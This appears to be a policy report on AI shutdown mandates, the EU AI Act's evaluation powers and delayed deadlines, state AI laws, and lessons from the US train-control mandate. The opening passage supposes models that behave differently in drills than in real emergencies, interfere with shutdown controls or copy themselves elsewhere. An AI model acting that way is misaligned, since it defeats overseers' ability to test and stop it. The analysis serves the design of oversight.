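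If a model can tell a drill from an emergency, even 300 successful drills put a bound only on its behaviour in drills. More drills of the same kind would not solve the problem.

How well a shutdown drill supports a certificate depends on how the switch works. Some switches rely on the model's cooperation, for instance by instructing an agent to finish its task and stop. A drill of such a switch partly tests the model's behaviour, which may change in a real emergency. Other switches cut off electricity or network access, or revoke passwords, from outside the model. Drills give much better evidence about these, provided the model cannot interfere with the controls or copy itself elsewhere beforehand.

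A useful certificate would name the model version and the date, describe the conditions of the drills, and state whether the shutdown switch depended on the model cooperating. It should lapse when the developer makes a major change to the model or gives it new permissions.

### The EU's power to evaluate models itself

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself, not just examine the company's evidence. The office may do this to check compliance when the information it has obtained from the company is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can fine a company that refuses access.

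The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and to match or exceed the access of the company's own employees. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the company to prepare for particular tests. The model itself may still react to signs of a test.

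These powers would probably allow the AI Office to examine a shutdown mechanism as part of an investigation into loss of control. The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this in urgent cases with a risk of serious damage if it finds on first examination that the company has broken the AI Act. The Commission could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had complied with the act.

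The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of these requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Several civil society groups have urged it to proceed to evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They argue that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

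Experience before August suggests that getting access may take time. ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas* (2026) reports that by early July Anthropic had authorised the EU's cybersecurity agency to use Mythos, but the agency had not tested it because Brussels and the company were still negotiating the conditions. A temporary American ban on giving foreigners access caused further trouble. OpenAI had been more accommodating with its model. The Commission now has a legal right to request access, but it does not plan to create its own evaluation mechanism until 2027. An American export ban could also conflict with a European request again.

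### The case against shutdown mandates

Critics argue that shutdown duties are impossible to meet. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face were among the companies that publicly opposed SB 1047, and Jackson reports complaints about its "technically infeasible requirements". The objection is right about released weights, because a law requiring developers to be able to stop every copy of a model would in effect forbid them to publish weights. It is weaker for models that a company hosts itself, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew two models in June. Lawmakers could answer much of the objection by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control.

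The danger of abuse is harder to dismiss, because an administration could use a shutdown order to punish a company it dislikes or to help a competitor. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties demanded an explanation of the legal basis for the June export controls, and that a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

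H.R. 9917 leaves much to discretion. Its definition of lost control includes an AI system that disregards an instruction in any "high-stakes context", which could arguably cover a hospital chatbot that ignores an instruction about the length of its answers. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Asking the Secretary does not suspend the order, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The bill does not specify when an order expires.

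Supporters reply that the government already shuts models down under fewer rules. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. Under the bill, an order would need a covered incident and a proportionate response, and the Secretary would have to report to Congress. This is a good argument for a shutdown statute, but a weaker one for the bill's wording. California's proposals to use the least restrictive measure and lift the order when the danger passes would improve the wording. An automatic expiry after, say, seven days unless a judge extended the order would protect companies further while still letting officials act within the first hour.

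## Staged deadlines in AI law and how they have moved

Many of the duties described so far have not taken effect, and governments have moved some of their start dates. The European Union and Colorado postponed important duties, while California brought some of its dates forward.

### Deadlines for companies and for regulators

A *calendar deadline* falls on the same day for everyone. From 1 January 2027, for example, the Illinois General Assembly forbids large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. Companies can plan for such a date, and officials can easily check whether they met it. Opponents can also concentrate their lobbying and lawsuits on the months before it.

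An *event-triggered deadline* starts running when something happens at a particular company. An Illinois developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In Colorado, a company whose automated system contributes to a decision against someone, such as a rejected job application, will have 30 days to explain the system's role, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The weakness of these deadlines is that the company usually learns of the event before officials do, so officials may not know that a deadline has started running.

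Other deadlines apply to regulators. The EU's AI Office has four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request for enforcement. Colorado's Attorney General must adopt rules on the 30-day explanations by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, so companies might not see the final rules until they have to follow them.

A company may be fined for missing a deadline, while an agency often faces only criticism. California's September executive order includes a clause that it creates no rights enforceable against the state, so nobody could use the order to sue the agency for missing one of its deadlines.

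### Why duties start in stages

A law cannot usefully require audits as soon as it is signed, because someone first has to write standards, auditors have to hire staff, and the regulator needs people who can read the reports. Developers also need time, and the law firm Cooley advises them to start well before the first Illinois audit because the internal structures an auditor will examine can take a long time to design.

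The Illinois act has two starting dates. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the disclosure statement and the whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and the audit begin on 1 January 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says most of the act's provisions take effect on the earlier date, including transparency reports on new models and incident reporting.

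In 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments made under its framework, although Illinois will not yet require the developer to have a framework. Developers that already publish one under California's law can presumably use that. The framework and audit requirements take effect on the same day, so an auditor hired in January 2028 could be reviewing an Illinois framework that is only a few weeks old.

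California has left more time between its steps. Its Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for verification organizations by May 2027 and open the register of auditors by December 2027. Registration becomes compulsory in January 2029, 13 months after the register is due to open.

Staging also creates more opportunities for delay, since each step depends on the one before. If a law needs three preparatory steps and each has an 80% chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, the chance that all three are ready on time is 51%.

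### The European timetable

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but legislators spread its duties over the following three years. Bans on certain practices and a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI took effect first, in February 2025. Duties on general-purpose models followed in August 2025, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026.

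The first duties on *high-risk systems* would have applied from that date. These are AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit (Annex III), and AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I). Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documents and provide for human oversight.

The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. The new dates are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

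| Duty or power | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices; staff understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August |
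| Bans on systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is 16 months for the high-risk uses and 12 for the products. The Omnibus did not postpone any duty already in force, but it did weaken one. Since February 2025, companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and they now only have to take measures that support this. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide, is therefore not quite right to conclude that the amending law rolled back nothing already in force.

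The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. Parliament had adopted its amendments on 26 March, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Negotiators had expected a deal with the member states in late April, but a dispute over the products in Annex I held it up, Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. A company that stopped preparing in the winter, betting on a delay, therefore saved money that more careful competitors had spent to meet the original date.

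Frontier developers gained little from the delay, because the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. These developers already had a grace period from August 2025 to August 2026, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them with fines.

### Whether the European delay was justified

The European Union said it moved the deadline because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products. Legislators concluded that the burden on companies had become heavier than expected and that keeping the original date would raise costs too much.

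Without a standard, a company has to guess what a regulator will accept, and may have to rebuild its system when the standard appears. The problem is worse for a system that needs an outside assessment before sale. Only a designated body may carry out that assessment, so if none exists, the company cannot lawfully sell even a safe system. This is a strong argument for delaying the outside assessment requirement, but a weaker one for delaying duties that a company can largely meet alone, such as keeping logs or having a person review decisions.

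The delay mainly harms the people whom these systems judge. An applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool in early 2027 will lack protections that the original law would have provided. Some of this harm will continue after the delay ends, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. If a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, it can still sell the same version in 2029 without complying. Under the old timetable, the tool would have had to comply from its first sale. One unit sold before the duties begin exempts every later unit of the same type and model. Providers and deployers must still bring older systems intended for public authorities into compliance by August 2030.

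Frequent updates will limit the harm from the exemption, because few AI products stay unchanged for long. But the exemption still gives companies a reason to release a system just before the deadline and then avoid major changes, including some that would make it safer.

Legislators could have let the duties begin in August 2026 and suspended the fines, as the EU had done for general-purpose models. Companies would then have started the work, and regulators would have seen early mistakes. But suspending fines would not have helped a company that needed an assessor, and careful companies would have borne costs that others avoided. Legislators would have done better than either option by starting the duties that companies can meet alone, with a year free of fines, and postponing those that need an outside body.

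The delay also rewarded the public authorities and standards bodies that had fallen behind, because nobody had to show progress to get the extra time, as American railways later had to under a train-control mandate. The Commission originally proposed to start the duties once the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council made those the fixed start dates instead. A fixed date is easier to plan for, and it prevents a slow standards body from deciding when the law begins. But if standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in the autumn of 2027, and companies will have good reason to expect another postponement. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first duties apply.

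### American states and South Korea

| Law | Starting dates | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China: interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | In force |
| California: SB 53 on frontier developers | January 2026 | In force |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | In force, within its grace period |
| Connecticut: SB 5, whistleblower provisions | Ban on retaliation in October 2026; anonymous reporting channels by January 2027 | Partly in force |
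| New York: RAISE Act | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Colorado: SB 189 on automated decisions | January 2027; first version due in February 2026 | Not yet in force |
| Illinois: SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Not yet in force |
| California: AB 1405 and SB 813 on auditors | Criteria by May 2027; register by December 2027; registration compulsory from January 2029 | Signed; the agency has to prepare the criteria and register |

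Colorado postponed its AI law and ended up with a different one. In 2024 its legislature passed the first American statute on AI in important decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. The law was due to start on 1 February 2026. Polis called a special session in 2025 to change its content, but legislators agreed only on a new date, 30 June 2026, according to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*.

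As that date approached, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

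The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, 11 months after the original date. It relies on disclosure and gives consumers rights such as asking for human review. It drops the requirements that companies take reasonable care against discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess a system's impact. The lawsuit and federal pressure contributed to this change, as did the first delay, which kept the old law out of force long enough for its opponents to act before any company had to comply.

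Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay even the new date. Meanwhile, the Colorado Attorney General's Office has been seeking public comments to help it draft the rules due by that date.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 as scheduled, but the Ministry of Science and ICT promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Unlike a postponement, a grace period requires companies to comply from the start, and it lets officials correct misunderstandings before they lead to fines. But a company willing to take risks may treat the year as a postponement anyway. Because the ministry promised "at least" a year, companies also cannot be sure when fines will begin.

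In California, Governor Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 made some deadlines for the two auditor laws about a year earlier, according to Mondaq. The order gave the Government Operations Agency less than eight months to write its criteria for verification organizations. Europe's experience suggests that such preparatory work tends to run late, and criteria written in a hurry may be poor.

The order speeds up the state's preparations but does not bring forward the duties on auditors, since only legislators can change the statutory date of January 2029. Newsom's successor, who takes office in January, could rescind the order, leaving the agency with the later dates in the two laws.

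Congress could delay the state deadlines much further. DLA Piper reports that the Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft, would override state laws on frontier developers for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the override. If such a law had passed in mid-2027, Illinois could not have begun its audits before mid-2030. None of the leading federal bills in December would override stronger state laws, but companies now preparing for January 2028 cannot rule out a later proposal that would.

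### The first audit of a new Illinois developer

Tarn Systems, a hypothetical company, crosses the Illinois thresholds in March 2029. Its audit duty begins 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, so the date depends on when it crosses the last threshold.

Suppose Tarn earned $700 million in 2028 and trains its first frontier model in early 2029. The computing total passes 10^26 operations on 15 March. Tarn then meets both tests, and its audit duty begins on 13 June 2029.

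Suppose instead that Tarn trained a frontier model years ago but earned only $400 million in 2028. Its 2029 revenue passes $500 million on 15 March. Illinois law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so Tarn does not qualify until 1 January 2030. Its audit duty begins on 1 April 2030, almost ten months later than in the first case.

Even the first date is open to argument, because the act covers anyone who trains a frontier model "or initiates the training of" one. If Tarn started the run on 10 January 2029 and always meant to pass 10^26 operations, the state could argue that Tarn qualified that day. The audit duty would then begin on 10 April, earlier than Tarn might expect.

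Tarn must begin to "annually retain" an auditor on these dates, but the first report would come later. If Tarn hired an auditor on 13 June 2029 and the audit took six months, it would receive the report on 13 December and have to publish it by 12 January 2030, ten months after crossing the threshold. Tarn might also argue that hiring an auditor at any time in the 12 months after 13 June satisfies a yearly duty.

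The 90 days apply only to the audit. Tarn needs a published framework and a disclosure statement as soon as it qualifies, so a company that starts writing them only when it reaches the threshold will be late.

### Eighteen months of AI progress

Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, just under 18 months before the first audits can begin. AI systems may change a great deal in that time. METR developed a common measure of their progress, which is how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, such as 50%, based on the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published estimates in 2026 that this task length doubles about every four months.

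Eighteen months contain about 4.5 such doublings, which would multiply the length of task by between 22 and 23 (2^4.5). The real interval between signature and first audit is slightly shorter, so the growth would be roughly 22-fold. If the best models could complete 16-hour tasks at signature, they could complete tasks of about 350 hours, or almost nine working weeks, by the first audit.

This calculation is very sensitive to the doubling time. Growth would be 64-fold if the doubling time were three months, but only about sixfold if it were seven. METR also considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the entire projected rise is beyond what it can measure well. The tasks are mostly self-contained technical work that a computer can score, and a model that does well on them may still struggle with a long project involving many people. Danger also does not increase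 in proportion to task length, so a model that can work 22 times longer on its own is not 22 times more likely to help someone make a weapon.

The figure is still a good reason not to write a particular test or danger score into a statute. Illinois largely avoided this mistake by letting developers set their own thresholds and requiring them to review their frameworks every year. The delay matters more because developers release new models in the meantime. A company that launches a model every six months could launch three between the act's signing and the start of compulsory audits.

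The same calculation gives four doublings, or 16-fold growth, for the 16-month European delay. That growth matters less there, because a tool that ranks job applicants can treat people unfairly whether or not it can work alone for a week.

### A deadline for government review

When a law requires the government to examine a model before release, the speed of that examination matters for safety. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides only for voluntary review. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reports that under the planned arrangement, developers could give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners.

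The American AI Security Act would make review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, access to a covered model and to information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

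The review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government failed to finish the review in time. The bill is before two House committees and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

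Letting a company proceed when the government is late gives the agency a strong reason to finish its review and assures the company that it will wait at most 60 days. It also prevents an administration from blocking a company it dislikes by delaying the review indefinitely. Delay also harms the public if it keeps a useful product off the market for no reason.

A shortage of reviewers could leave some models unchecked. Suppose the agency had two teams, each needing 30 days to review a model, and five developers submitted models on the same day. The teams would finish two reviews on day 30, two on day 60 and the last on day 90. Even with every extension, the fifth developer could release its model after day 60 without a completed review. Such queues are plausible because the bill would also require a review before a developer releases a substantially modified model, and companies update their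 models often. Gottheimer argues that outside testing groups lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, so they could not easily take over the backlog.

A developer might also gain by responding slowly. If it answered the agency's questions on day 29, the reviewers would have little time to use the answers. The law could prevent this by pausing the review period whenever the developer owes the agency information.

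Under the opposite default, the fifth model would stay off the market until the agency reached it on day 90. That would be safer in this example, but officials would have little reason to hurry. The public would blame them for approving a model that later caused a disaster, but would rarely notice a useful model that arrived six months late. A company still waiting for an answer might also have no decision to challenge in court.

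Other federal bills differ in what happens when the government does not act by a deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order restricting a model would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Commerce Department renewed it based on a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Inaction would also favour the developer there, even though the government would already have found an imminent catastrophic risk. Inaction would favour the government under the AI Kill Switch Act, because a company's request for reconsideration would fail if the Secretary of Homeland Security did not answer within five days.

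The better default depends on whether the developer can undo a release. A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it if a late review finds a problem, so letting the release proceed after 60 days is defensible. Nobody can recall published weights, so a missed deadline should not count as permission to publish them. For hosted models with worrying early test results, the law could allow release to a small group of vetted customers until the review is complete. The company could then start selling its product, and the agency would still have time to act before the general public could use it.

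## Extensions with conditions: the American train-control mandate

In 2008 the US Congress ordered railways to install train-control safety systems by the end of 2015, and most missed the deadline. Congress then gave the whole industry three more years, and offered up to two further years only to railways that met a list of requirements. This second offer was a *conditional extension*, which the EU did not use when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI. The railways finished in December 2020, so the mandate can be studied from start to finish.

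### The 2008 law

*Positive train control* slows or stops a train automatically when its driver fails to. Equipment beside the track and a computer on the locomotive exchange data by radio about the train's position, its speed and the signals ahead. If the driver exceeds a limit, the computer applies the brakes. The law defines it as a system designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

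On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal while its driver was texting and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. President Bush signed the train-control mandate five weeks later. An earlier House bill would have allowed two-year extensions, but Congress removed that option from the final law, according to *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015), a report to Congress by the rail safety regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration. A narrower Senate bill had set the deadline at the end of 2018.

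The railways had little commercial reason to hurry. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) cites official estimates from 2009 of more than $10 billion for installation and $850 million a year for maintenance, compared with safety benefits of $90 million a year. The version that most railways chose was expected to bring them little or no business benefit.

### Why most railways were late

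The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 29 railways in 2015. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) reports that 20 of them expected to finish one to five years late, and only five expected to have their own tracks ready on time.

The deadline was too short for such difficult technology. A railway had to combine more than 20 major components, many of them new, and one small railway found thousands of defects in testing. Only two firms were making the central servers, and only two were making the on-board computers. One commuter railway reported that some of its costs had tripled.

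The system also needed radio frequencies, which more than half of commuter railways still lacked in April 2015. Freight railways had put up about 10,000 radio poles without the required environmental and historical review. The communications regulator asked them to stop, and they lost at least a year.

Public bodies caused some of the delay. Congress authorised $50 million a year in grants for five years but provided the money for only one. The rail regulator had 13 technical staff to support the railways. Safety plans could exceed 5,000 pages, and the regulator took about seven months to review the first one.

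But railways facing similar obstacles had made very different progress. By July 2015 BNSF, which had tested an early version before the mandate, had fully equipped 2,389 of its 6,000 locomotives. Union Pacific had fully equipped none of its 6,532, though it had fitted 1,855 radios. Metrolink, the commuter railway in the Chatsworth crash, had equipped all 109 of its locomotives.

### The threat to halt service

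The Federal Railroad Administration announced that it would enforce the deadline from 1 January 2016. It could fine a railway $16,000 a day for each unfinished track segment, or $25,000 if the violation was wilful. One segment left unfinished for a year could therefore cost between $5.8 million and $9.1 million. The regulator could also prohibit service on particular routes, but it acknowledged that this might disrupt passenger and freight traffic for a long time.

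The railways used the same prospect to bargain with Congress. Several large freight companies threatened to stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals on unequipped lines, because running those trains would break the law. They increased their pressure about a week before GAO's report came out, according to Transport Topics' *GAO Urges Congress to Allow Rail-Safety Deadline Extension*.

An extension looked likely until May 2015, when an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles an hour, more than twice the limit, and derailed, killing eight people. Train control would have prevented the accident, and the effort to extend the deadline stalled, according to METRO Magazine's *GAO* (2015). Congress still passed the extension in October, two months before the deadline.

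### What the second extension demanded

The new deadline for every railway was 31 December 2018. Under the U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems*, a railway could get up to 24 months more if, by that date, it had:

- installed all the equipment in its plan;
- acquired all the radio spectrum it needed;
- finished training its staff;
- adopted a revised schedule for completing the work as soon as practicable;
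- certified in writing that it would comply fully by the date in that schedule;
- begun partial operation.

The last condition depended on the kind of railway. Amtrak and the largest freight companies had to be running the system, at least as a demonstration in regular service, on most of their required territories or route miles. Other railways had to demonstrate it on only one territory or meet a substitute test set by the government.

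The regulator had to approve an extension for any railway that met the conditions, and had to point out deficiencies within 45 days so that the railway could correct them. It could not extend a deadline beyond 2020. These rules left little room for favouritism, or for a railway to win extra time by lobbying the agency.

Each railway's plan also had to state how much equipment it would install and how many employees it would train by the end of each year. Each railway reported its progress annually, and the government published the reports. The regulator could fine a railway for missing a yearly total, so it could act before 2018. The regulator also required quarterly reports and used them to identify railways at risk of missing the deadline. Before 2015 its monitoring was much weaker, and GAO found that the annual reports often lacked the detail needed to follow individual railways.

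### Completion, and accidents during the delay

By March 2018, 13 of the 29 commuter railways planned to seek more time, according to Insurance Journal (2018). At the end of that year, four of the 41 railways reported they had finished, and the other 37 had applied for the extension, according to Mass Transit's *All railroads make PTC statutory deadline*. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020) reports that the regulator extended the deadline for nearly all of them. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced completion two days before the final deadline.

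| Date | Progress | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 (forecast) | 39% of freight locomotives fully equipped | Federal Railroad Administration |
| March 2018 | System operating on 45% of freight-owned and 24% of passenger-owned track | Insurance Journal |
| June 2018 | Operating on 66% of required freight route miles | Congressional Research Service |
| End of 2018 | 4 of 41 railways finished | Mass Transit |
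| End of 2019 | 4 of 42 railways finished; most of the others in advanced testing | GAO |
| 29 December 2020 | Operating on all 57,536 required route miles | Federal Railroad Administration |

The Congressional Research Service puts the passenger share in June 2018 at 2%, which is hard to reconcile with the 24% reported in March.

Between the passage of the 2008 law and 2018, federal accident investigators examined 22 accidents that train control could have prevented. Some of these, including the one in Philadelphia, happened before the original deadline, so the extension did not cause them. But two fatal Amtrak accidents happened during the extension: a derailment in Washington state in December 2017 and a collision in South Carolina in February 2018. In both places installation was under way but the system was not yet operating.

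The regulator estimated in 1999 that train control could have prevented an average of seven deaths a year. At that rate, a five-year delay would result in about 35 preventable deaths if no railway switched on any part of the system until the last day. The actual number was probably lower, because much of the network was running the system well before 2020.

### Why an expected extension weakens a deadline

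Suppose a railway can save $20 million by delaying and faces a $100 million fine if it misses the deadline. If it is sure the government will enforce the deadline, it will comply. If it thinks there is a 90% chance of an extension for everyone, the expected fine is $10 million, so delay pays. In general, delay pays when the saving exceeds (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *p* is the chance of an extension and *F* is the fine. With a 90% chance of an extension, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter this railway.

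An extension also becomes more likely as more companies are late. A government can fine one late railway, but if 35 are late, it must either disrupt much of the country's transport or change the law. Each company therefore has less reason to fear a penalty if it expects the others to be late too.

The railways had early signs that Congress might extend the deadline. In 2012 the Senate approved a provision for yearly extensions up to the end of 2018, and a House committee approved a deadline of 2020. Neither became law, but Congress eventually chose these two dates.

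Refusing to extend the deadline would not have solved the problem, because by 2015 most railways could not have finished in time whatever the penalty. Several told GAO that an extension would not change their plans.

### How far the conditions solved the problem

Conditions reduce what a company gains by waiting. In the example above, suppose the railway must install all its equipment to qualify for an extension and can postpone only the testing, which saves $5 million. If it does nothing, it saves the full $20 million but doesn't qualify and faces the $100 million fine. If most other railways qualify, the government can impose that fine without stopping the whole network.

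The record partly fits this account. In March 2018 GAO warned that 7 to 19 commuter railways might neither finish on time nor qualify for an extension through a demonstration. By the end of the year every railway had filed documents claiming completion or eligibility. By June 2018 the railways had working equipment on 93% of freight locomotives.

But the conditions may not have made the railways finish any sooner. In 2015, before Congress extended the deadline, the commuter railways' trade association projected completion by 2020, and most of the railways GAO interviewed gave dates between 2016 and 2020. The industry finished at the end of that period. During those years the technology also matured and the railways received public money, and there was no comparable group of railways without the conditions to compare them with. A conditional extension can therefore end in full compliance,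 but it is unclear how much the conditions contributed in this case.

They also produced a rush to qualify, followed by a slower year. Only one passenger railway had applied by 21 September 2018, according to GAO. Between March and December 2019, no further railway finished, and 24 of the 42 remained at the same stage, though some extended their testing to more track. In February 2020 the regulator still considered eight railways at risk of missing the final date. The obvious remedy is to set yearly targets for the extension period itself and fine railways for each one they miss. The law allowed fines for departing from the revised schedule, but the yearly totals it specified were for equipment and training, which a railway had to complete before it could qualify.

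The 2020 deadline was more believable than the first. Four railways had shown that the job could be done, most others had only testing and connections left, and the regulator had no power to grant more time. Congress could still have changed the law, but a few late railways would have had a much weaker case for an extension than an entire industry.

Freight companies feared that if they finished first, faults in the new system would slow their trains while competitors ran normally. In the 2015 law, Congress therefore also suspended certain operating restrictions that would have applied when the system failed. The suspension lasted until a year after the last of the largest freight companies had finished. During that time, a railway had to run at least as safely as it had before installing the system.

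### What the comparison offers AI regulators

AI regulation shares several of the conditions that made the railways miss their deadline. A few companies provide services on which many others depend, outside specialists are scarce, and regulators have small staffs. Developers also depend on one another's systems, as one railway's trains run on another's track. If every large developer missed a deadline for a shutdown capability, a government would hesitate to switch off all their models, as the American government hesitated to stop the trains.

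A conditional extension for that capability could require a developer to have a complete inventory of the running copies of its model, cut-off controls outside the model, trained staff and one successful drill on a live service. An inspector could check each of these, and the developer would have only wider testing left to do in the extra time. None of the AI laws in force or due to take effect in 2027 offers developers an extension on such terms.

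The main difference is that the railways had a fixed target, because the regulator settled the technical requirements in January 2010 and did not fundamentally change them. A locomotive equipped in 2014 still counted towards the total in 2018, but a safeguard tested on one AI model may fail on its successor. A developer could meet every condition for an extension with one model and replace that model before the extension ended. AI extensions should therefore be much shorter than the railways' two years, and the developer should have to repeat the relevant tests for each major release.

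The danger during a delay is also harder to estimate with AI. Congress had a rough idea, from decades of accident reports, of how much harm each extra year of unprotected trains would cause. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophic AI accidents, and the danger may grow as models improve.

The railways' fixed target did not guarantee that the equipment would keep working. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2013 crash in Spain that killed 79 passengers after staff had turned off the train's control system because it was faulty. Since 2021 American railways have had to report how often their control systems fail to start, cut out or malfunction, and how often the systems brake a train. A developer that has met a shutdown deadline would likewise need to keep reporting failed drills.

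AI regulators have an option that rail regulators lacked. Trains had to keep running during the delay, and Congress did not act on the Federal Railroad Administration's request for power to require other safety technology on unfinished lines. An AI developer, however, can keep its existing models in service without releasing a more powerful one. A government could therefore grant extra time on the condition that the developer does not release a more capable model, or use one extensively inside the company, until its shutdown capability works.

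## Penalties, regulators and the gaps in enforcement

The American rail regulator could fine a railway for each day it missed a deadline and stop trains on unfinished lines. The European Commission now has comparable powers over AI developers. In California, New York and Illinois, the state's attorney general usually has to persuade a judge before a developer that breaks the law faces any consequence.

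### From detection to restriction

Officials first have to detect a breach and obtain evidence of it. They can then require the company to correct the problem or fine the company. In serious cases, they can restrict the product.

| Step | European Union | California | New York (from January 2027) | Illinois (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a breach | AI Office, from developers' reports, complaints and whistleblowers | Office of Emergency Services, from incident reports; Attorney General, from whistleblowers | Office in the Department of Financial Services, from incident reports | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, from incident reports and later from redacted audits |
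| Demand information | Commission, by formal request or its own evaluation of the model | Attorney General, by subpoena | Attorney General, through general powers or a lawsuit | Attorney General, through general powers or a lawsuit |
| Order correction | Commission | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, where the law allows an injunction | A court, where the law allows an injunction |
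| Fine | Commission | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| Restrict the product | Commission | No official; possibly a court under general law | No official; possibly a court under general law | No official; possibly a court under general law |

The Commission can take every step itself, although a company can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), an article in the German trade publication etailment. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models.

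The American states rely more on what developers report about themselves. Incident reports go mostly to an agency that cannot sue, so in California and New York a second office has to take up the case. Illinois avoids this handover by also sending the reports to the Attorney General.

### What a breach can cost

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the penalty clause of SB 53, California's frontier AI law. It applies when a large frontier developer:

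- fails to publish or send a compliant document;
- makes a forbidden false statement;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California State Assembly.

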